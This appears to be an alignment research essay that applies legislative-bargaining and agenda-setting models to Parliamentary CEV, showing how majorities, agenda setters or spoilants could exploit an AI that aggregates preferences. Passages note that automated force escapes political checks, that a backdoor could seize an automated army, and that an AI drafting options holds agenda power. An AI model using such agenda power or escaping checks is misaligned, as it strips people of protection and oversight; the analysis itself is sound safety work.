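With these utilities, the partners end up worse off than they began whenever each person has more than about 17 units to lose. Belonging to the winning majority then doesn't protect them against expropriation. All five would be better off if they could trust one another to reject every proposal, since each would keep 1,000 units. But each delegate expects the next proposal to pass, because any proposer can find two others who are just as afraid of being left out.

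Eraslan, in *Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, proved that when players are risk-averse and agreement needs less than unanimous consent, all stationary equilibria of the standard game give the same payoffs. So members accept the same low terms for their votes in every such equilibrium. Harrington (1990), in *The Role of Risk Preferences in Bargaining*, found that without unanimity, attitudes to risk affect both a member's chance of joining the winning coalition and the terms they accept. If members don't differ too much, being relatively risk-averse can be an advantage, because proposers prefer partners who accept less. This advantage disappears when everyone is equally risk-averse, because nobody then accepts less than anyone else.

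### Dividing a loss that nobody gains from

So far the proposer has gained from what others lose, but some losses benefit nobody. Suppose that dredging the reservoir produces 100 loads of toxic silt, which must go on somebody's land. Kim and Lim (2024), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, compare this kind of problem to sharing out filthy water among people who aren't thirsty, and show that it differs from dividing 100 units of water by more than a minus sign.

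When the neighbours divide clean water, Ada's favourite outcome is to get all of it. Every unit that goes to a partner comes out of her share, so her delegate offers partners the bare minimum. When they divide silt, the best her delegate can get her is none, however strong the delegate's position, and she doesn't mind who gets it instead. Her delegate can therefore spare the partners entirely without making Ada worse off.

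As a result, the game has many stationary equilibria. If a rejected proposal doesn't add to the silt, each delegate expects 20 loads on average from another round and will accept up to 20 now. In what Kim and Lim call the most egalitarian equilibrium, Ada takes none, two partners take 20 loads each, and the other two take 30 each. At the other extreme, Emil takes all 100 and the other four vote in favour. Any division in between that gives the proposer nothing and two partners no more than 20 loads each can also be an equilibrium. Each delegate's expected loss before the lottery picks a proposer is the same in all these equilibria.

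Kim and Lim give reasons to expect the extreme division. The egalitarian division depends on partners voting yes when they are exactly indifferent, and on proposers calculating that point of indifference correctly. A proposer who worries that somebody might vote no by mistake can put the whole loss on one person, and everybody else will be glad to agree. When a group divides gains, a larger coalition means that more people get something, but here Emil is worse off under a majority of four to one than under a majority of three to two in which Dina shares the silt with him.

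Kim and Lim ran an experiment in 2018 with 271 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Each student started a game with 400 tokens, and groups of three or five had to decide how to divide a total deduction equal to 50 tokens per member. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity. Each rejected proposal increased the total deduction by 20%. The students played 12 or 15 games, anonymously and without talking, and the groups were reshuffled for each game.

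In the last five games, majority-rule groups of three put nearly the whole loss on one member. In majority-rule groups of five, 62% of approved proposals put nearly all of it on one person and another 27% put it on two. Proposers assigned themselves no loss in 60 of the 70 approved proposals from these larger groups. Almost 80% of the members voted yes, and groups rarely needed a second round. Proposals became more unequal as the students gained practice.

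Groups that needed unanimity spread the loss much more widely, and their proposers kept part of it. In theory, the proposers should have kept 20% of the loss in groups of three and 4% in groups of five. On average they kept more than that, but still less than the other members.

A student in a group of five who bore the whole 250-token loss still had 150 tokens left, plus a fee for turning up. Kim and Lim assume in their theory that a player can bear any loss, but they also calculate what a limit would change. For the five neighbours, a cap of 30 loads per person would rule out every stationary equilibrium except the most egalitarian one. A cap on individual losses can therefore change how a majority divides a burden, as well as preventing the worst cases.

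In the Heidelberg experiment on dividing earned money, students largely respected what others had contributed. *Sharing the Burden of Endogenous Negative Externalities* (Baranski and Kim, 2023) tested whether people would similarly assign costs to those who caused them. Groups of three first chose how much to produce, with each choice adding to a shared pollution bill, and then bargained over who should pay. Under majority rule, most proposals charged the entire bill to one person. That person was often a heavy polluter, but a substantial share of outcomes charged people who had polluted little and spared those who had polluted a lot, especially when a heavy polluter made the proposal.

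Baranski and Kim also describe an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which minorities fared better. Groups elected one member to decide what everyone contributed to a shared project. The elected member could have put the cost on a minority but very rarely did. An elected decision-maker answers to more people than a proposer drawn by lot, which may explain part of the difference. The delegates in the basic bargaining model are in the same position as the proposer drawn by lot.

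People want to take part in dividing a gain because they expect to benefit, but they would rather avoid dividing a loss. Kim and Lim point out that a group can keep people from staying away by agreeing to put all the losses on whoever doesn't show up. Each person then prefers to attend and risk being assigned a loss, so the option to leave protects nobody.

### A majority that mildly wants to hurt the rest

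Ada's delegate gives up nothing by choosing who gets the silt, so even a faint dislike of Emil is enough to settle the matter. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies the same fact to a much larger case. In it, an AI acts on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people, 51% of whom form a solid majority that agrees about everything. The majority thinks it would be "sort of nice", all else being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible.

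Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Let H be the outcome that the majority likes best, which hurts the 49% as much as possible and gives the 51% everything else they want. Every member of the majority prefers H to any alternative, including one that is identical except that it does not hurt the 49%. H therefore wins every one-on-one vote with 51%, and any rule that meets the criterion must choose it.

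Suppose that H gives each member of the majority a thousandth of a unit of utility and takes a million units from each member of the minority. The result is the same, because a one-on-one vote counts only which option each person prefers, not by how much. Adding up utilities on that scale would rule out H, but it would bring back the problem of who sets the scale.

Letting the AI choose among lotteries over outcomes doesn't help either. Scott Garrabrant's Lottery Condorcet criterion applies the same idea to these lotteries. Each member of the majority gets the most from a lottery that produces H with certainty, so that lottery wins every comparison, including those with compromises that would give the minority some chance of being spared.

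The argument depends on the majority being solid. Suppose there are 100 voters, and the 51 who want to hurt the other 49 split 26 to 25 over whether to paint the reservoir's boathouse red or blue. All 51 care more about the boathouse than about hurting the 49, who don't mind what colour it is. "Red and harm" now loses to "blue and mercy", because the 25 who want blue join the 49. "Blue and mercy" loses to "red and mercy" by 26 to 25, and "red and mercy" loses to "red and harm" by 51 to 49. No option beats all the others, so the Condorcet criterion doesn't require any particular choice, and the minority has votes worth bargaining for. A minority can easily get people to give up a mild wish to hurt it when those people disagree about something they care about more.

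It is hard to say how often billions of idealised delegates would agree so completely. On most questions that divide people today, no 51% share a single favourite outcome. However, Cederborg notes that extrapolation could change this if many people turn out to want to share the majority's values. The majority's members also don't need to agree about everything, as long as they all rank the same outcome first.

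"As much as possible" is also doubtful, because hurting people takes resources, and a majority that barely cares would stop using them this way once it had a better use for them. Cederborg excludes this by assuming "all else equal". The doubt may not matter much in practice, because a very capable AI could do terrible things with few resources.

### What retaliation can and cannot protect

Cederborg claims that potential losses and risk restrain such majorities in ordinary politics. In this example, suppose hurting the minority is worth m to each member of the majority, and each of them would lose c in a civil war. They go ahead only when m is greater than c. In ordinary politics c is large, so they go ahead only if they strongly hate the minority or stand to gain a lot.

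Two models add this kind of cost to legislative bargaining. In *Cooperation and Retaliation in Legislative Bargaining* (Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras, 2021), "active" members can increase the amount to be divided if they support a deal, or destroy part of it if they don't. "Passive" members can do neither. Proposers include active members more often, and active members earn more on average. Some winning coalitions are larger than the quota requires, because paying a potential saboteur can cost less than the damage they would do.

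One of their examples is the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Midwestern states with heavily polluting power stations withheld their support until they received compensation in the form of free emission permits, worth about $2 billion a year in 2019 dollars.

A newer version gives exact conditions. Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper (2025), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneously Productive/Destructive Legislators*, divide the pie into a fixed part Y, available whoever supports the deal, and an amount h that each active member in the coalition adds. When there are at least as many active members as the quota requires, proposers include all of them only if

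Y/h ≤ n(1−d)/d.

Suppose that the five neighbours maintain the reservoir's channels, and the group loses h of its 100 units for each neighbour who stops work. The fixed part is then 100 − 5h, and with d = 0.8 the condition reduces to h ≥ 16. A proposer must also offer 16 units to win a vote, so a proposer includes Emil only if the group would lose at least that much if he stopped work in anger.

If h is only 10, the proposer gives two delegates 12.8 units each for their votes and lets Dina and Emil walk off the job. That leaves 80 units in total, of which the proposer keeps 54.4. Giving all four others 12.8 units would leave the proposer with only 48.8. The threat of retaliation has therefore left the group with less water without getting Dina or Emil any. More patient delegates demand more for their votes, so the problem gets worse as d approaches 1.

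These models support Cederborg's claim only for people whose resistance would hurt the majority more than excluding them would benefit it. The threat of resistance doesn't protect passive members, who can't strike, riot or sabotage anything. When a coalition in the 2021 model is larger than it needs to be, all its members are active, except perhaps the proposer. The proposer may leave passive members with nothing while paying off active ones. Outside the model, children, the very ill and people without citizenship are plausible examples of passive members.

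Other kinds of bargaining strength can also backfire. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, having a good fallback made exclusion more likely. A good fallback means the others must offer Emil more for his vote, but it doesn't make ignoring him any worse for them. The power to disrupt also means they must offer him more, but it hurts them if they ignore him.

The threat also has to be credible. Once a vote has gone against them, Dina and Emil may gain nothing by wrecking the channels, especially if they need the water that still flows. Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras assume that active members carry out their threats anyway, because they will bargain again and want others to take them seriously. Without that commitment, a proposer could prevent the damage with a tiny payment. In a single, final vote on a successor AI, members would have no reason to build such a reputation.

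This example adds retaliation to the earlier illustration's loss floor. If excluding Emil lets the proposer seize his property, worth 1,000 units, Emil must be able to do at least 1,016 units of damage to make including him worthwhile for the proposer. The more a majority can take from someone, the larger the threat that person needs, and the loss may leave them too weak to retaliate at all.

Ordinary politics has not always protected minorities from such losses. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner 2015) models when one group in a conflict will try to eliminate another. It predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions constrain how groups share the resource income, and labour is not very productive. Data on countries and ethnic groups confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, among other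 factors. The bargaining models predict exclusion in roughly the same conditions, because the wealth being divided doesn't depend on the victims' work and the perpetrators therefore lose little by eliminating them. Cederborg is right that a majority that barely cares is deterred by what it stands to lose, but what it stands to lose depends on whether the economy needs the minority and whether the minority can fight back.

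### When the minority has nothing left to withhold

A very powerful AI could weaken both conditions. On the economic one, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need their work and support, and will respond less if AI displaces people from most economic roles. It compares this future with states that live on oil revenue, including Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison is too bleak, since most citizens of those two countries are not poor by world standards. A ruler who doesn't need people may still provide for them, but if the ruler stops, they can't threaten to strike.

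A minority's ability to fight back depends on who controls force. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), dictators have needed supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, but would no longer need them if they had an automated army and police force that always followed orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise argues that any group in control of a superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape political checks and balances. These arguments usually concern a small group, but a 51% majority whose AI enforces every decision would be in the same position.

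In the bargaining model, automation increases Y, the wealth that arrives regardless of who supports the deal, and reduces h, the amount that any person's cooperation adds or their resistance destroys, so the ratio Y/h grows without limit. Casas and colleagues find that as this ratio rises, proposers first stop including active members whose votes they don't need. At still higher ratios, proposers begin to replace active members with passive ones, whose votes they can win with a smaller share. When h reaches zero, the model becomes the standard one, and half of the other delegates get nothing or, if no rule forbids assigning losses, the largest loss the floor allows. In Cederborg's example, c falls to zero and any m above zero is enough.

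AI need not reduce everyone's power to retaliate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that someone could take over an automated army through a backdoor or a cyberattack, and that even a group outside government might build one. If a minority controlled one of several powerful AI systems, a majority would have good reason to include that minority in a deal. This would protect people with access to such systems and give everyone else a reason to acquire one.

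In Parliamentary CEV, a single AI carries out the result of one vote, so there is no such counterweight after the decision. People could still retaliate beforehand by refusing to help build the AI or by obstructing the project. That would give some leverage to engineers, chip makers and governments, but very little to someone like Emil, whose cooperation the project never needed.

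## How control of proposals and repeated votes concentrates gains

In the standard bargaining model, a lottery decides whose delegate makes each proposal, so everyone has the same chance of getting the proposer's advantage. Many real procedures give that advantage to one party, which political scientists call an agenda setter. For example, a committee chair decides which bills reach the floor, and the builders of an AI parliament might decide, or let the AI decide, which plans the delegates vote on.

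### Leading a majority in circles

Suppose Fay, the engineer who runs the sluice-gate AI, has no vote and no water, but chooses every proposal. She wants the reservoir for a bottling plant. Each neighbour starts with 20 units of water, and Fay calls three votes in a row.

| | Ada | Bo | Carl | Dina | Emil | Fay | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | |
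| After vote 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 37 | Carl, Dina, Emil |
| After vote 2 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 76 | Ada, Bo, Carl |
| After vote 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 96 | Ada, Dina, Emil |

Each proposal passes because it gives three neighbours one unit more than they had. Yet all five would prefer the original division to the final one. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did over the boathouse, and Fay uses this by choosing where to start and stop.

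In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies differ in several respects, an agenda setter who puts proposals in the right order can lead a majority to any outcome. His result is limited because it depends on voters treating every vote as the last. Carl's delegate accepts 21 units without noticing that Fay will soon take them back, a mistake an idealised delegate wouldn't make.

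Later work suggested that voters' foresight would restrain the agenda setter. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast (1984) studied a setter who must announce the whole list of proposals in advance to voters who look ahead. This setter can reach only policies that beat the starting policy, or that beat another policy that does. However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* pointed out that this literature considered only one type of agenda. Agendas have more influence under the other types that parliaments commonly allow, even when voters are strategic.

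### Delegates who look ahead

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In each of a fixed number of rounds, voters choose between the proposal and the current default policy, and only the policy that survives the last round takes effect. The voters foresee everything that will follow, but neither they nor the setter can make binding promises.

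Their main example has four policies and needs only three voters. Here the voters are the delegates of Ada, Bo and Carl, and Fay again sets the agenda.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay (no vote) | W | X | Y | Z |
| Ada | Z | W | X | Y |
| Bo | X | Y | Z | W |
| Carl | Y | Z | W | X |

All three neighbours prefer Z to W. The other pairings each split two votes to one: W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, Y beats W, and Z beats X. The policy in force at the start is Z, Fay's least favourite, and there are three rounds.

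Working backwards is easiest. In the last round, the delegates only have to compare the proposal with the policy in force. If Z is in force, only Y can beat it, so Fay proposes Y and gets it. If Y is in force, she gets X, and if X is in force, she gets W.

Now suppose that two rounds remain and Z is in force. Fay proposes Y. The delegates know that accepting Y will lead to X in the last round and that keeping Z will lead to Y. Ada's and Bo's delegates prefer X to Y, so they vote for the proposal. If Y is in force with two rounds left, Fay proposes X. Accepting X will lead to W, and refusing it will lead to X in the last round. Ada's and Carl's delegates prefer W to X, so they vote yes.

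In the first round, with Z in force, Fay proposes Y. Accepting Y eventually leads to W, and refusing it leads to X. Ada's and Carl's delegates prefer W to X, so the proposal passes.

| Policy in force | Outcome with 1 round left | With 2 rounds left | With 3 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

Fay gets her favourite policy, although all three neighbours would rather have kept Z. Ada's delegate helps vote down Ada's favourite because defending it would lead to X. The three delegates could save Z by promising one another to reject every proposal, but unless the promise were binding, it would fail in the last round, when Bo's and Carl's delegates would both prefer Y. If Fay had to announce her list in advance, she could get only X.

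Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. They prove that the setter then gets her favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, if and only if the choice is manipulable.

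The condition can fail. In a variant of the example, no policy is better than X for both Fay and a majority. If voting starts from Z, Fay gets X, however many rounds there are. A short list of options may well contain a stopping point like X. A dispute about a single quantity, such as the height of the dam, may also have one, because no majority will vote to move from the middle voter's ideal height towards Fay's.

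Ali and colleagues show that such stopping points almost always disappear when there are three or more separate issues and each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever lies closer to it. The setter gets her way even if the voters nearly agree with one another and she wants something far from what any of them want. She can therefore gain by tying a dispute to other issues, including settled ones. A solid majority can prevent this by voting for its favourite policy and refusing to move.

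### Three votes to take everything

If proposals can move water or money between people, the choice is always manipulable. As long as any neighbour has something, Fay can propose to take it and share a little of it with everybody else. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in the working paper *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, calculate how many rounds she needs. With n voters and a quota of q votes, the number is

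n / (n − q), rounded up.

Each proposal needs q votes, so Fay can take everything from the other n − q people. She then repeats this with the next n − q, until nobody else has anything left. With five neighbours and a quota of three, she can take from two people at a time. One round gives her 40 units, two give her 80, and three give her all 100.

Foreseeing this doesn't help the delegates. Suppose Fay would take from Emil last. If the delegates reject her first proposal, she still has two rounds, which are enough to take everything from the other four. Ada, Bo, Carl and Dina get nothing however their delegates vote, so only Emil's delegate has a reason to vote no.

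A larger electorate hardly slows Fay down. Among 8 billion people, she needs at most three rounds under any quota up to two thirds, 10 rounds under a 90% quota, and 100 under a 99% quota. The formula fails only when q equals n, because Fay then needs every vote and can't take from anyone. If a group can win without a person's vote, Fay can form that group and take what the person has, so only an individual veto protects that person.

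The formula also doesn't depend on how much people own. If the delegates may reassign houses and savings as well as water, the same three votes are enough to take those too. When the proposals include public projects, Ali and colleagues find that the setter takes all the benefits and leaves the voters with all the costs, so projects go ahead even if they cost more than they are worth. This holds whether accepting a proposal ends the talks or leaves it open to further amendment.

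The result for transfers depends on what delegates do when they are indifferent. Ali and colleagues assume that a delegate who is indifferent between two final outcomes always resolves that tie in the same way. Without this assumption, they construct an equilibrium with three voters in which the setter can't take everything, though only one voter keeps anything. The setter can't win over the others with small gifts because they know she would take the gifts back in the remaining rounds.

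Real agenda setters are less powerful than Fay. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that chairs of congressional committees have a disproportionate influence on policy, but that influence is far less than a dictator's. Chairs have to work with one another, and their colleagues can remove a chair who abuses the position. An AI parliament would have such checks only if its designers included them.

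### Why the agenda setter wants a deadline

Fay's power in the four-policy example comes partly from the fixed number of rounds. Suppose voting could continue for as long as she kept winning. If Y were in force and she proposed X, Bo's and Carl's delegates would see that W would soon replace X. Both prefer Y to W, so they would vote against X. Fay would get Y, which is no better for her than the result of a single round.

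A deadline solves this problem for the agenda setter. In the last round she can offer X without anyone fearing that W will follow. Ali and colleagues prove that, when the list of policies is finite, adding a limited number of rounds never hurts the setter, and having unlimited rounds is never better for her than having one. When transfers are possible and the quota is no more than two thirds, the deadline needs to become known only three rounds ahead. An agenda setter therefore has a reason to invent a crisis or a launch date.

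Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, find a similar result with only two periods. A setter who will also set the agenda in the second period can exploit the legislature completely in the first. Members vote for proposals that benefit few or even none of them, because their support preserves their chance of joining the next winning coalition. Even a unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good for the people whose delegates supported it.

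Voters have more reason to defend one another when there is no deadline. In Diermeier and Fong's *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (2008), one setter keeps making proposals until she no longer wants to change anything. A majority of the other members protect each other's benefits to secure their own long-term bargaining positions, which limits what the setter can take.

### When each agreement becomes the next status quo

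So far only the final policy has mattered, but laws and budgets usually take effect at once and stay in force until a new vote changes them. Suppose the neighbours divide 100 units every year. A lottery picks a delegate to make one proposal, and if it fails, last year's division applies again.

Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, found an equilibrium of this game in which whoever makes the proposal ends up taking everything. To see how this can happen with five neighbours, suppose that Ada got all 100 units last year and that Bo's delegate now proposes 100 for Bo. Carl, Dina and Emil get nothing whether the proposal passes or fails. Their delegates may as well vote yes, since the next proposer will take everything in any case and might be one of them. In the standard model, Bo's delegate would have had to offer two partners 20 units each. Here the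 delegate only has to match what they would get if the proposal failed, which is nothing.

Kalandrakis (2007), in *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, extended the result by showing that each period's proposer takes everything from the third period on, whatever the initial division, the delegates' patience or their chances of proposing. If one delegate makes all the proposals, that delegate takes everything from the second period on.

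If the lottery is fair, each neighbour still averages 20 units a year, but in any given year four of them have no water. That average doesn't help someone who can't survive the first year without water. Kalandrakis also found that the equilibrium no longer holds if the utility of an extra unit falls steeply enough as people get more. Water probably meets this condition, because the first few units keep a person alive.

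### Coalitions that last

The same kind of game can also produce a stable division. In *Dynamic Coalitions*, Baron and Bowen (2013) describe coalitions whose members prefer keeping their deal to competing for partners again. Suppose only Ada, Bo and Carl share the reservoir, and Ada and Bo get 50 units each every year. If anyone breaks the deal, the next proposer picks one of the other two at random for a new 50–50 split, which then lasts. Before the proposer and partner are known, each neighbour can expect a third of the water on average.

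Ada's delegate could try to take all 100 units this year. Carl's delegate would vote for this, because Carl has nothing to lose and would have a two-thirds chance of joining the next coalition. But Ada would get 100 units once and then expect only 33.3 a year, instead of 50 every year. If d is the discount factor for a year's delay, she does better to keep the deal when

50 > 100 × (1 − d) + 33.3 × d,

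which means that d must be greater than 0.75. Patient partners therefore leave each other's shares alone.

Carl's delegate can also propose replacing Bo with Carl while keeping Ada's share at 50 units. Ada would be no better or worse off, and Baron and Bowen assume that delegates keep the status quo when they are indifferent. If Ada's delegate accepted such offers, Bo could lose his place whenever Carl's delegate proposed.

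A stable deal protects Bo at Carl's expense. When each year's proposer takes all the water, Carl gets it about one year in three, but he never gets any if the other two keep their deal. Baron and Bowen also find equilibria with larger coalitions, including some in which outsiders receive a share. Members may even keep a wasteful policy for fear of losing their places in the coalition if they try to change it.

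*Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2015) considers any quota below unanimity and any division that gives a positive share to enough people to pass it. It shows that if the members are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they adopt that division at once and never change it. That division may give something to everyone, leave out every person whose vote the coalition doesn't need, or waste nearly all the water. The model therefore can't be used to predict which of these a parliament of patient delegates would choose.

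Laboratory evidence suggests that people often choose to share. Anesi and Seidmann report that in Battaglini and Palfrey's experiment on this kind of repeated bargaining, 45% of agreed divisions were close to equal. Students in one-off experiments also shared more than theory predicts, so it isn't clear how much of the sharing came from the changing status quo.

### Protecting others to protect oneself

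*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) explains how people without formal protection can come to defend one another's property. In its first example, five people hold ten indivisible blocks of wealth. Suppose Ada has 1 block, Bo 2, Carl 3, Dina 4 and Emil none. A change needs three votes, and Emil's delegate makes all the proposals and has the only veto.

If there were only one vote, Emil's delegate could take everything from Carl and Dina, leaving Emil with 7 blocks. Ada's and Bo's delegates would support this because Ada and Bo would lose nothing. But if voting continued, Carl and Dina would have nothing left to lose, so their delegates would support a proposal to take everything from Ada and Bo. Ada's and Bo's delegates foresee this and refuse the first proposal.

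This still does not protect everyone. The holdings settle only when three of the four people without a veto have equal amounts and the fourth has nothing. For example, Ada, Bo and Carl could end with 3 blocks each and Emil with 1, while Dina, who started as the richest, has none. If one of the three equal holders loses a block, at least two others will lose something in the changes that follow. All three therefore oppose the loss, and together they have enough votes to stop it.

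A protective group needs n − k + 1 members, where n is the number of delegates and k is the quota, because that is the smallest number of members without vetoes who can block a change. Members who don't fit into a complete group end up with nothing. With 101 delegates, one veto holder and a simple majority, there is one protective group of 51, and the other 49 members without vetoes get nothing. Someone in a small minority can't rely on being in the protected group.

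This mutual protection also depends on the members being equally vulnerable. Diermeier and colleagues show that giving one member of a group a veto, or raising the number of votes needed to pass a proposal, can break up the group and lead to a new round of expropriation. When holdings are unequal, richer members may defend poorer ones, but poorer members don't defend richer ones.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds a similar restraint between two bargainers. Each can commit, at a small loss, to demanding a certain share, and incompatible demands destroy that period's surplus. If past agreements set the starting point for later ones, patient bargainers can demand equal shares almost all the time. If the starting point doesn't depend on what they do, neither ever commits to demanding less than everything. But Pei's model has no third party who could help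 one bargainer outvote the other.

### Why the models disagree

Several assumptions separate the models in which one person takes everything from those in which people protect one another.

| Model | Patience | What indifferent delegates do | Vetoes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalandrakis | Any | Accept the proposal | None | Each proposer takes everything |
| Baron and Bowen | High | Keep the status quo | None | A coalition keeps its deal |
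| Anesi and Seidmann | High | Depends on the proposal | None | Many different divisions can last |
| Diermeier and colleagues | High | Accept a tiny payment to agree | At least one | Equal groups protect their members |

Idealised delegates would probably meet the condition on patience if the people they represent care about the future. The condition is stricter when wealth can be divided more finely. Diermeier and colleagues assume that everyone would rather wait one period to hold one more unit than have their present holding now. With ten blocks, this requires a discount factor above about 0.92. If the same wealth comes in 100 units, the figure rises to about 0.99. Kalandrakis's model allows any division, which may help explain why a single proposer can take everything even without a deadline.

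Anesi and Seidmann's conditions overlap with Kalandrakis's, so equally patient delegates might end up in either pattern, depending on what they expect from one another. The designer of an AI parliament therefore can't secure the better result just by making the delegates patient and intelligent.

### Who drafts the options, and how often to vote

Newberry and Ord let common sense determine which motions the delegates consider. This is reasonable for choosing a dinner, but if the delegates are choosing a successor AI, somebody has to turn people's wishes into designs detailed enough to build, and there are far too many possible designs to list. Whoever writes the designs, whether a developer or the present AI, has some of Fay's power. A successor AI would also settle many issues at once and could move wealth between people, so the choice would very likely be manipulable.

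A single ballot to which every delegate can add options removes much of this power, because nobody can lead the voters from one policy to the next. Even a single yes-or-no vote on Fay's own proposal limits her to 40 units instead of 100. But these limits hold only if there is really only one vote. Shortlists, run-offs and revised drafts can serve as extra rounds, and Fay needs only three.

Rotating the right to propose is not enough to spread the gains if the delegates know which round is last. Ali and colleagues cite a model of public spending by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which the proposers change but the last one is in effect a dictator. A small chance of stopping after each round would be safer than a fixed end, because the delegates would never know that a round was the last. This may be hard to arrange in a project with a launch date or a limited computing budget.

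A parliament that votes separately on each question can also fall into the cycles that Newberry and Ord acknowledge. If every change uses up some resources, the parliament can return to its original policy with fewer resources than it started with. The four-policy example shows that it can also stop at a policy that every voter likes less than the original one. Parliamentary CEV avoids such sequences by holding only one vote.

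However, a single final vote also removes the delegates' reason to protect one another. Ada's and Bo's delegates defended Carl and Dina only because another vote would follow, and none would follow a vote on a successor AI that nobody can later replace. A single vote is therefore safer against an agenda setter, but an open-ended series may be safer against a majority if the delegates are patient and expect one another to defend the status quo. A short series with a known end carries both risks, because it gives an agenda setter time to act and the delegates have no reason to protect one another in the last vote.

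The models of repeated voting also assume that people who lose their property keep their votes. Once Carl and Dina have nothing left to lose, Ada's delegate has reason to fear them only if their delegates can still vote. If a coalition can use an early vote to remove those delegates from the parliament, it can take Carl's and Dina's property without facing their delegates in a later vote.

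## How a lottery baseline rewards those who want to harm others

Under proportional chances voting, delegates negotiate as if a lottery would pick one ballot to carry out if talks failed. This is a random-dictator baseline, because each delegate compares every offer with the chance that one randomly drawn delegate will decide everything. It gives small groups bargaining power they would lack under majority rule, and it gives the most power to people who sincerely want others to suffer.

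### Why a majority deals with small groups

Newberry and Ord point out that a lottery baseline gives even a strong majority a reason to bargain. A party with 90% of the delegates, for example, still faces a 10% chance that someone else's first choice will win.

How much it should offer is easy to work out. Suppose a group holds a share p of the votes, and everyone else agrees on a best outcome worth 1 to each of them. If the lottery picks the group's ballot, each of the others loses D and ends up with 1 − D. Without a deal, the others expect

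(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − D) = 1 − pD,

so they will accept any deal that costs them less than pD. This limit rises with the size of the group, and also with how much everyone else would hate its first choice. The table applies the formula to several groups that each make up 1% of the voters. A payoff of 0 means that the others get nothing from the AI but come to no harm.

| What the 1% want most | Others' payoff if that ballot wins | Most the others would give up |
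|---|---|---|
| A bird sanctuary on part of the shore | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| All the resources for themselves | 0 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else to suffer mildly | −1 | 0.02 |
| Everyone else to suffer badly | −100 | 1.01 |
| Everyone else to suffer appallingly | −1,000,000 | 10,000.01 |

The lottery treats the birdwatchers and the selfish group as its designers would want. A selfish 1% can get at most 1% of what there is, and the birdwatchers get less because granting their wish takes little from the others. The hostile groups are no larger, but they have far more influence over the AI. Cederborg writes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that people get more power over the AI the more harm they want it to inflict.

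### The point at which the others give up everything

In a note he added to his reference page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this observation to Cederborg and quantifies it. He calls the hostile voters spoilants, meaning agents who sincerely, rather than as a tactic, prefer outcomes that are terrible for others. He also assumes that most people's utilities have a "negative skew", so that an enemy can make someone's life worse by much more than a friend could make it better with the same resources.

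Let p be the spoilants' share of the population. The others value their preferred future at 1, nothing at all at 0, and the spoilants' preferred future at −h. Without a deal, they expect

(1 − p) − ph.

With p = 1% and h = 100, this comes to 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. The others would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so 1% of the population can "steal the entire future", as Yudkowsky puts it, by demanding that the AI use every resource as they wish in return for not hurting anyone.

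The others reach this point when (1 − p) − ph falls to zero, which happens at

h = (1 − p) / p.

| Spoilants | Value of h above which the others would give up everything |
|---|---|
| 1 person in 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |
| 1 person among 8 billion | about 8 billion |

Below the threshold, the others would give up only part of what they have, about half when p = 1% and h = 50. Above it, they would accept losing everything and suffering some actual harm as well. They will agree to any outcome better than (1 − p) − ph, which at the same p is about −9 when h is 1,000 and about −10,000 when h is a million. If h has no upper limit, neither does the loss they will accept, even if there are very few spoilants. Such a parliament can therefore make people arbitrarily worse off with the votes of their own delegates.

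These figures are the most that spoilants could extract, and a skilful negotiator for the other side might concede less. But the calculation overstates the others' bargaining position by assuming that they all want the same thing. If the 99% instead consist of 99 equal groups, each of which values its own plan at 1 and every other group's plan at 0, then each group expects only 0.01 − 0.01h, and the threshold falls from 99 to 1. The groups can raise the threshold again by first agreeing on a plan among themselves.

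People can bargain with someone who wants to harm them without accepting any harm. Cederborg describes a man called Steve who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for something else, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. The worse the punishment Steve wants, the more influence he gets.

### Fanatics, heretics and a lesser punishment

Cederborg's original case, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, involves people who wouldn't give up their aims in exchange for galaxies. It assumes, in the parliament's favour, that every delegate represents one person perfectly, with no mistake in working out what that person would want or in turning it into a utility function. If the procedure still produces a terrible outcome under these assumptions, better engineering won't fix it.

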